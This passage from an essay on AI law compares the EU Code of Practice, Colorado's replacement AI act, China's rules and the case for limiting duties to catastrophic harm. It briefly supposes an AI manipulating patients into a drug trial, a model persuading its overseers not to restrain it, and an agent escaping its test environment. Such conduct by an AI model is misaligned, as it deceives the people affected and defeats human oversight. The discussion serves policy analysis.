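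The Code also treats the specified risks more strictly later in the process. For each one, the developer must define measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. In both cases, the developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

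CDT and its allies won back a little between the third draft and the final text. The third draft listed the secondary risks for "potential consideration", whereas the final Code says signatories will draw on them. The final Code also adds a capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. But the developer still applies the test, and it has an obvious interest in keeping its list of risks short.

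The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. According to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing on 30 July 2025, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance by other means.

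### Why the Code became narrower

The number of firms cannot explain the change. The chairs of the safety chapter said they had always assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. They assumed this both when discrimination was on the list and when it was off.

The remaining possible explanations are the harms themselves and opposition to covering them. The drafters' explanation was about the harms, and their decision to keep manipulation gives it some support. Manipulation is contested and hard to measure, so a company trying to get rid of awkward duties would presumably have wanted it removed too. Keeping it makes sense if the drafters were asking whether a risk grows out of advanced capabilities. But they had also received 336 submissions on the second draft, and their published explanation doesn't attribute the change to any of them. The drafting record therefore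 rules out the number of firms as the explanation, but it isn't enough to determine how much lobbying mattered.

There is also a practical reason to think discrimination was a difficult fit. Wang, Barocas and their co-authors argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) that tools for predicting things about people raise similar problems wherever they are used, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover hiring, lending and housing. General-purpose models have no such common purpose. A model might screen tenants in one product and write bedtime stories in another, and the two products share little beyond technical features such as training compute. Rules that try to cover every use end up, in the paper's phrase, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

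On this view, a developer testing a model for discrimination before release can't foresee most of the decisions in which the model might discriminate. The paper recommends that regulators concentrate on uses and their effects. The Code's drafters similarly left discrimination mainly to the rules on AI systems.

### The delay

Leaving discrimination to those rules is a problem because they do not yet apply. The duties on systems for purposes such as hiring and lending were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those on AI inside regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One of the reasons for dropping discrimination from the Code's list was that the chapters on AI systems would cover it. They will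 now leave it uncovered for at least sixteen months longer than the drafters could have expected, which makes CDT's objection look stronger than it did in 2025.

The Commission's main justification for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The breadth of the duties could explain this, since a medical device and a hiring tool fail in different ways and need different tests. The number of companies could equally explain it, since fifteen frontier developers can discuss an unclear rule with the regulator directly, but thousands of software vendors need a written standard. Many companies also wanted the delay. The duties on frontier models went ahead on schedule, but they differ from the high-risk duties in the harms they cover, the number of firms they bind and the opposition they faced, so comparing the two doesn't show which factor caused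 the delay.

The number of harms seems not to have been the whole problem, because the same law that postponed the high-risk duties also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The new bans forbid something fairly easy to describe, whereas the postponed duties require companies to run elaborate procedures.

Enforcement has barely begun, and the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The duties on general-purpose models, which include reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter said that the staff of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, were excellent but few, and constantly facing urgent deadlines. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing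 the Act to 200. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, rules designed for a handful of developers could have the same problem of numbers as the rules on high-risk systems.

### Colorado: one harm, many firms

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is usually counted among the broad laws, though it dealt mainly with one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination. Its breadth lay in the very wide range of businesses it covered. A bank, a hospital or a letting agency could be a deployer under the act, and the duty of reasonable care applied to deployers as well as developers. *Free to Build*, a newsletter (aicentral, 2026), lists risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the act's other requirements.

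When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, he expressed concerns and called for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review, 2026). The legislature then moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026 (law firm Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). A federal lawsuit followed, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer.

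The replacement, SB 26-189, passed quickly. Its sponsors introduced it on 1 May, four days after the court's order, according to the official record of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

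The official record gives dates, votes and a summary of the new law, but no reason for the repeal. Lathrop GPM (2026), another law firm, reports that businesses had criticised the old act's broad risk-management obligations and impact assessments. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, describes the 2024 law as "pretty aggressive" and himself as perhaps a little ahead of his time. The federal government was also hostile to state AI laws, and Lowenstein Sandler mentions a Trump administration executive order challenging them.

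The lawsuit probably explains why the legislature acted in May 2026, with the old starting date only weeks away, but not why legislators wanted a different law. CBS News reports that they had been working on a revision since the governor signed the original, two years before the court's order.

### What Colorado kept

The new law applies to technology that materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its duties are mostly about information and review:

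- A developer must give deployers documentation on the intended uses of its tool, its known limitations, the categories of training data and how to arrange human review.
- A deployer must tell people when they are dealing with such a tool. If the decision goes against them, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language.
- People can ask for their data, correct factual errors in it and request a meaningful human review.
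- Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

The attorney general enforces the law but, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the duty to prevent discrimination is gone. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the new law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of AI tools. A software vendor therefore can't use its contracts to pass all of that liability to its customers.

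The old act would have required both an employer and the vendor of its screening tool to take reasonable care to prevent the tool from marking down women. Under the new act, a rejected applicant can find out that a tool was involved and ask a person to review the decision. But she would have to suspect discrimination and pursue it herself, and she sees only her own result. The employer or the vendor could much more easily find a pattern across ten thousand applications, but the law no longer requires either of them to look for one.

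Colorado is weak evidence against covering many kinds of harm, since the repealed law concentrated on one. It is better evidence against covering many firms, though still weaker than it first appears. The new law makes accommodations for some health-care organisations, insurers, lenders and educational institutions, but Morrison Foerster (2026) says it still applies broadly. Almost every legislator voted for the new law, so covering many businesses was evidently tolerable once the duties were lighter.

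The better explanation is that Colorado imposed demanding procedures on a large and varied group of firms, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies. The well-documented opposition from industry was aimed largely at those procedures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which also had demanding duties, even though it would have applied to only a few very large developers. Neither state's record can show whether the politicians were persuaded that the stricter duties were unworkable or simply gave way to pressure.

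### China's broad rules

China's rules cover more kinds of harm than Colorado's did and have been in force for over three years. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the main instrument, the Interim Measures for generative AI of August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register the model with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individuals' rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

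A national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into tests. It covers 31 categories of risk, from forbidden content and discrimination to unreliable service, and sets numerical thresholds for the evaluations. It also covers training data before release and monitoring afterwards. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it describes what a provider's assessment should look like, so a company that ignored it would risk its registration. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

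China's rules cover both consumer protection and political censorship, and "safety" in them includes protecting the government from criticism. A democratic legislature could not adopt the whole list. Broad definitions carry this risk, although it comes from what the Chinese government put on the list, not from the list's length.

China has weaker rules on the extreme risks at the centre of the American laws. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which official standards and cybersecurity bodies updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. In December 2024, seventeen leading Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments to test their models before release. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the existing rules mainly target content and security harms, and recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and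 make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. China thus has binding duties on everyday harms and mostly guidance on catastrophic ones, nearly the reverse of California's SB 53.

Concern about frontier risks is growing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It finds that misuse, false information and failures of critical systems are already causing harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. The report states that it does not represent any country's position, so it indicates where expert opinion is moving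 but not what regulation will come next.

Much less is public about how strictly regulators apply the rules. Registration gives them a powerful enforcement tool, since they can stop a service before it reaches anyone without having to prove harm in court. But outsiders can see little of the testing. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without publishing the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported in November 2025 that it had evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Chinese developers and judged two high-risk. This shows official attention to misuse, but it was a research exercise, not a penalty.

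China's experience shows that a government can keep duties in force that cover dozens of harms and many firms, so neither kind of breadth is enough on its own to keep a law from lasting. Weak industry opposition is a plausible reason the rules have lasted, because Chinese companies can't fight a regulation as xAI fought Colorado's. But this is hard to test, since companies that object may do so in private, and the government has its own strong reasons for wanting control over content. The rules' survival also doesn't show whether they work. A regulator that can refuse registration can make companies comply with all 31 categories on paper, but Chinese users may or may not suffer less discrimination as a result.

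## Why limit the duties to catastrophic harm?

China's rules show that broad duties can last, so the setbacks in the EU and Colorado are not enough to justify a minimal core. Its supporters make four main arguments. First, people with opposed values can agree on a short list of disasters. Second, ordinary lawsuits work badly for the largest harms. Third, companies can test for harms named in the law, and auditors can check those tests. Fourth, a short list gives officials less power over speech.

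### Agreement without a shared theory

Legislators often agree on what a law should do without agreeing on why. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, explains that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

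People with different views can support a duty to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A general might support it for fear of terrorism, and someone who worries about human extinction might support it because an engineered pandemic could cause it. A libertarian who dislikes most regulation can still think that preventing mass killing is the state's job. They can agree on this duty without settling how powerful AI will become or whether large technology companies are good for society.

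Discrimination is harder to handle this way. Sunstein gives the example of people who favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. A statute that contains only the principle they share leaves whoever applies it to settle the disputed cases. A developer under a duty to prevent discrimination would face this dispute as soon as it had to choose between a hiring tool that ignores race and one that corrects for past disadvantage.

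Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They worried about a split between researchers who work on present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who work on the dangers of much more advanced systems. They suggested that the two groups cooperate where a practical problem is urgent and the theoretical dispute is unlikely to end soon. As one precedent, they cited the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the arms control treaty of 1972.

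However, Stix and Maas suggested cooperation on more than catastrophic harm. The areas they proposed were norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from technologies that shape their beliefs and behaviour. The American frontier laws cover neither of the last two. If researchers from both groups can agree on a policy against disinformation, the overlap between them is wider than the minimal core, or at least different from it.

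People who agree on the harm can also disagree about the remedy, as the debate over SB 1047 showed. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, praised the bill's aim and called its precautions reasonable. But he thought they would not be enough, because nobody knew how to make the models it covered safe, and he wanted developers to pay for the harm their models caused even if they had followed every rule. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, finds it puzzling that Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, commentators who favour targeted rules on catastrophic AI risk, objected to the bills that contained them. They complained that terms were vague and that state enforcers had too few resources. Frazier also thought the penalties in New York's RAISE Act might be too small for large companies and too large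 for small ones.

Salib replies that complaints like these apply to almost any law, and that the narrow bills had fewer of these faults than the average AI bill. They applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, and they let them choose their own precautions. He also thought that other states might copy a well-drafted law instead of writing an incompatible one. This has largely happened, since California, New York and Illinois now share almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. But the version of the RAISE Act that Salib defended required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. New York later replaced it with a lighter version.

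The states agreed on the list of harms once the duties were light. Colorado's lighter law on everyday harms also passed easily, which suggests that agreement depends at least as much on how heavy the duties are as on which harms the law covers.

Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement can be brittle because its makers never worked out its limits. The meaning of "loss of control" is a likely point of disagreement. One supporter may take it to mean a model that nobody can shut down, and another may take it to mean any AI agent that escapes its test environment. They may discover the difference only when a regulator first tries to apply the phrase.

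### Where lawsuits stop working

Injured people can usually sue whoever carelessly harmed them, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care. Safety duties that apply before any harm are worth their cost only where this incentive is too weak or lawsuits work badly for some other reason. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a law journal in 1984, identifies four factors that determine which method is better:

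- **Knowledge.** Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage if companies understand the risk better than the regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters too little if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Liability also deters too little if victims can't tell who harmed them, or if each has lost too little to sue.
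- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to supervise companies that may never hurt anyone.

Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on typical accidents, and that activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints.

The second factor gives the clearest argument for a minimal core. Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. A precaution that costs $20 million and removes the risk would leave society $80 million better off on average. But a firm that cared only about money wouldn't buy it, because it costs $10 million more than the expected liability it removes.

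The same firm has adequate incentives for smaller harms, as the table shows. In each row the chance of the accident is 1%.

| Size of the harm | Expected harm | Firm's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The firm has as much reason as society to prevent harm up to $1 billion, but above that its incentive stops growing. This assumes that victims always sue and win, and it ignores the firm's reputation and the consciences of the people who run it. Still, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that the effect occurs in practice.

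One difficulty is that the biggest AI developers own far more than $1 billion. Trout asks which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Both have grown enormously since, so they are now more likely to survive a claim of that size.

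The argument therefore doesn't justify the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, at least for the richest developers, who could pay such a claim in full. The argument is much stronger for an engineered pandemic, which could bankrupt any of them. Smaller firms are the least able to pay, but the state laws excuse them from the heaviest duties.

Trout finds that other distortions matter more than developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can use the results without paying for them. Each company also gains from being first to market, while the whole industry would share the loss of reputation after a disaster. These pressures can make even a solvent developer take too little care. They are weaker for small accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because customers who know about a fault can go elsewhere. This difference is still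 a reason to treat catastrophes separately, even for companies that could pay for the harm.

Shavell's third factor, the weak threat of lawsuits, is more awkward for supporters of a minimal core because it also applies to many everyday harms. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that a screening tool marked her down, and a million people who each lose $20 are unlikely to sue. If the weak threat of lawsuits justifies regulating catastrophic harms, it seems to justify regulating these too.

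If a solvent company pays for only one in ten of the harms it causes, courts or regulators can in principle make up the difference by charging it ten times the loss each time it pays. Raising damages cannot deter a company that ordinary damages would already bankrupt. Even against solvent companies, however, higher damages help only if somebody sometimes detects the harm, and some diffuse harms give nobody a legal claim. The gap in ordinary law is therefore a good reason for the duties to cover catastrophes, but a weaker reason to exclude all other harms.

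### Liability and insurance for catastrophes

Reformers could instead try to fix liability law. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts currently ask the wrong question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that did all the usual testing would likely escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the model's safeguards would probably fail. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are subject to *strict liability*. Anyone who does these things must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were.

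During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic proposed that developers share liability for an actual catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practice. Weil rejects this, partly because he thinks best practice is inadequate. He also argues that a rule triggered only by a catastrophe takes effect when it is least useful. The company may be bankrupt, the courts may no longer function, and if humanity were extinct, nobody would be left to sue.

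His alternative is to make companies pay heavily for near misses. In his example, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond the victims' losses, based on the much larger disaster that a deceptive system might have caused.

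Punitive damages for near misses can cover the harm from a catastrophe only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If that amount is $20 billion, they could cover $20 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover $200 billion, which is far less than a severe pandemic would cost. If near misses are rare, Weil thinks governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with new drugs. To set the damages, courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, and he admits that the methods for this don't exist yet.

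Weil's proposal is therefore broader than a minimal core because developers would be liable for harms far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. Courts would make the largest awards for harms that revealed a catastrophic risk. A threshold of 50 deaths makes sense for a duty to prevent disasters, but in a liability rule it would exclude the cases in which a court can still make the developer pay.

Trout's proposal is closer to a catastrophe-only scheme, but it concerns insurance and leaves the choice of liability rule open. Trout compares two ways to make AI companies carry insurance. The first is "broad" and "shallow": many developers and deployers insure against many kinds of harm, for around $100 million each, and insurers may exclude the worst cases. Trout expects this to achieve little, because insurers would mostly wait to see what went wrong and would put little effort into preventing disasters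 they had excluded.

The second is "narrow" and "deep". Only a few frontier developers would have to buy cover, and only for specified catastrophes, but the cover would be at least $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude CBRN weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, which existing policies almost always exclude. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. They would pay a yearly premium for the risk of a remote disaster, and could lower that premium by being safer. Because the insurer could lose so much on a few clients, it would have a reason to study how a catastrophe might happen.

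Finding an insurer would be difficult. Trout thinks the ordinary market would probably fail much above $500 million, so the government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, or threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. The American nuclear industry has insurers of both kinds. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. Even on favourable assumptions, $2 billion of cover would pay for only a fifth of the harm in the $10 billion example, so such insurance could supplement preventive duties but not replace them.

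### Testing for a listed harm

The third argument is that duties limited to catastrophic harm can be more precise. A developer can't know when it has done enough to prevent harm to "society as a whole", but it can test whether its model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, record the result and show it to an auditor. Stix and Maas make a similar point about agreements. They contrast a certification scheme that specifies safety tests with a vague principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which is easy to sign because it doesn't commit anyone to much.

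But tests don't measure the harm as precisely as the statute defines it. SB 53 defines an outcome, while a test before release measures what a model can do in a laboratory. To estimate the risk of that outcome from a test result, somebody has to judge who would misuse the model, whether they could get the materials, and what would stop them.

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined these problems in the first version of Anthropic's safety framework. A good measure must be valid, meaning it measures the intended thing, and reliable, meaning different evaluators get the same result. Kasirzadeh doubted that the framework's risk levels could be shown to be valid or reliable. One reason was that they depended on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. If the testers fail, the model may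 be safe, or they may have been less inventive than a real attacker.

The framework also assessed models one at a time, although an attacker might combine several models that are each harmless alone. It counted only devastation "directly caused" by a model, and Kasirzadeh saw no rigorous justification for its thresholds, which were on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The state laws have since improved on the causation test by requiring only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. Their thresholds are also far lower, at 50 deaths. But the size of that difference supports the complaint that these numbers are choices that nobody has derived from a theory of what makes a harm catastrophic.

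Kasirzadeh was writing about an early framework, and developers have since revised theirs. But the Institute for Security and Technology made much the same complaint in 2026.

Supporters of a minimal core can reply that an uncertain test is still useful. An auditor can check that a developer ran the tests it promised, used competent testers and acted on the results, even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous the model is. Developers can also allow for error by adding safeguards well before a model reaches the dangerous level, as Kasirzadeh recommends for the higher risk levels. This is a reasonable defence of testing for catastrophic risks, but supporters of broad duties could defend testing for bias in the same way.

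Some everyday harms are easier to measure than catastrophic ones. An employer can compare how often its screening tool rejected men and women. People would still argue about which differences are unfair, but they would have data. Catastrophes are rare, and Trout notes that insurers avoid AI's catastrophic risks partly because there are almost no past losses to learn from. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery shows that a rule against a non-catastrophic harm can also be fairly precise. The need for precision is a good reason to define each duty carefully, but it doesn't show that the duties should cover only catastrophes.

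### Limiting what officials can do

The last argument is that broad duties could give officials too much power. Sunstein observes that legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what they require. In a law on factory emissions, such wording gives officials power over machinery. But a chatbot's output is language, so an official who decides what counts as a safe answer may be deciding what millions of people read about an election or a war.

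Suppose a law required developers to reduce the risk of "harmful disinformation", and a regulator could delay a model that did not comply. The regulator could censor the model indirectly by asking how it answers questions about immigration or vaccines, because a developer with a release date to meet might change the answers. After the next election, a different regulator could ask for the opposite changes. In the United States the developer could sue on free-speech grounds, but a lawsuit takes time and antagonises the agency whose approval the company needs.

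Broad safety duties can let governments control what AI models say about politics. China, for example, tests models for "core socialist values." Limiting the duties to a short list of physical disasters makes such demands much harder to justify. If the law covers only harms such as a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths from a nerve agent, an official could hardly use it against a chatbot's opinion of the president.

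This is a strong argument against duties on disinformation or manipulation, but a much weaker one against other duties that go beyond catastrophic harm. A duty to check hiring software for bias gives officials power over employers, and a duty to test a medical device gives them power over manufacturers, but neither gives them much influence over political debate. A legislature could add both and still keep regulators away from speech.

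A narrow law can also give officials dangerous powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order could halt a company's model for 45 days. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted to punish a company for its politics, or to help a competitor, could exaggerate an ambiguous test result to justify such an order. Because the tests are uncertain, outsiders would struggle to show that the finding was dishonest. Even if the company won in court, it might have lost 45 days of business and many of its customers.

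The bill's time limits and hearings guard against some of this. Anthropic's draft bill, which requires a court order, would protect companies better against a dishonest official but could delay the response to a real emergency.

An emergency order would at least be public and unusual, so journalists and legislators could question it, whereas pressure over the wording of a chatbot's answers could continue for years without anyone outside the company noticing. But a narrow emergency power is far more drastic than a fine, and a short list of harms does little to restrain an official who is willing to lie about one of them. Critics of the RAISE Act feared that the state's attorney general would choose cases badly, and Salib points out that any enforcer can use discretion well or badly. His defence of the narrow bills also relies on other limits, including capped penalties and the developer's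 freedom to choose its own precautions, both of which legislators could put into a broad law.

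## Why extend the duties beyond catastrophe?

The arguments for a minimal core are good reasons to cover catastrophes but weaker reasons to exclude other harms. Supporters of a broad scope want the law to reach harms that already happen every day, dangers that nobody has listed, and damage that builds up too slowly to count as an incident. They also question who decided which dangers belong on the list.

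### Harm that is already happening

AI tools can turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. According to UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that their images had been turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, the figure was 1 child in 25. The estimate comes from nationally representative household surveys by UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos, which questioned children aged 12 to 17 and one parent or carer of each child. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another survey, of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

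These figures depend on what victims know and are willing to disclose. A girl who doesn't know her classmates are sharing a fake image of her can't report it, so the true number may be higher. It may be lower if some respondents mistook ordinary photo editing for AI. But even if the figures were much too high, there would still be a great many victims.

None of this is a catastrophic risk under the American frontier laws, because the images don't kill anyone or damage property, and the 1.2 million victims were not harmed in a single incident.

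Defenders of a minimal core can reply that a harm isn't more important just because it has already started. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that a model would help cause a pandemic that killed 50 million people, the average would be 50,000 deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die from such a pandemic. Another reason to put catastrophes first is practical, because legislators can watch a recurring harm, see which remedies work and amend the law, but they may get no second chance after a pandemic.

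This is a good reason to act early on catastrophes. But every year it becomes a weaker reason to leave out sexual deepfakes, because legislators have now had time to observe the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a discovery from 2023, when researchers learned that well-known image generators had been trained on a public dataset containing hundreds of child sexual abuse images. It is also much easier to find out whether a duty works when the harm already exists. UNICEF could repeat its survey in two years and compare the numbers, whereas a year without an engineered pandemic is very little evidence of whether the law meant to prevent one works.

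The argument is weaker on who should bear the duty. UNICEF wants governments to criminalise making and possessing such images, developers to build safeguards into their models, and digital companies to stop the images circulating. Only the safeguards are a duty on developers. The number of victims shows that somebody should act, but not how much of the work belongs to the company that trained the model.

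### Dangers that are not on the list

A closed list covers only the dangers that legislators thought of and could agree on. The state frontier laws have no catch-all, so a new danger stays outside them until the legislature acts.

Manipulation is a useful test case because the EU's Code of Practice names it and the American frontier laws do not. The omission once looked reasonable because early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and a debating system built to compete with professionals could not match their performance.

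The evidence changed in June 2026, when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether theirs was a human or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

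The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's opinions, in points, compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Choice of topics, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
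| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The best human persuaders in every group except the online workers could win up to £1,000. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

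In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

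The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner had made things up, so a campaign willing to lie would have lost little by doing so, at least within a single conversation.

Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, about ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. A chatbot that talks to the same person every week might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this.

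The participants were also paid to take part, and the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, whereas a voter can delete an unexpected campaign message. The human persuaders were strangers writing text, so the results may not apply to a trusted friend or to someone speaking face to face.

The experiments measured persuasion, which is not always harmful manipulation. The AI was told to give people information, and a donation to Save the Children is hardly harmful. The study shows that models have an ability that could be dangerous if misused. It doesn't show how much harm anyone has done with that ability, but lawmakers rely on tests of whether models can help with weapons, which have the same limitation.

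Manipulation is an imperfect example of an unlisted danger, because American legislators could have included it. Anderljung and colleagues warned about persuasive, personally tailored disinformation in 2023. But the example does show how new evidence can make a list outdated. Leaving manipulation out was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, yet the state laws will exclude it until somebody amends them. They don't cover a model that persuades a million voters of something false, though they might apply if a model talked its own overseers out of restraining it, because that could count as evading control.

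It may seem unfair to punish a company for failing to prevent a danger that nobody had identified. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that managing the risks of frontier models requires looking beyond their intended uses. But they also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. After a disaster, a court could easily say that the developer should have foreseen it.

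A legislature can avoid most of this unfairness by requiring developers to look for unlisted risks and report what they find, without making them liable for everything they miss. This would also reduce the worry about government control of speech, because no official would have to decide which opinions are safe. A developer could, for example, repeat the persuasion experiment on topics from across the political spectrum and publish the size of the effect.

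One remedy the experiment suggests is to make chatbots slower and briefer, but that would also make them worse at useful tasks such as explaining a mortgage. The evidence on manipulation therefore gives much stronger support to a duty to measure and disclose how persuasive chatbots are than to a duty to make them less persuasive.

### Many small harms

The frontier AI laws in force count harm one incident at a time. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how AI could destroy civilisation without any one incident being responsible. In this *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The more familiar *decisive* risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival.

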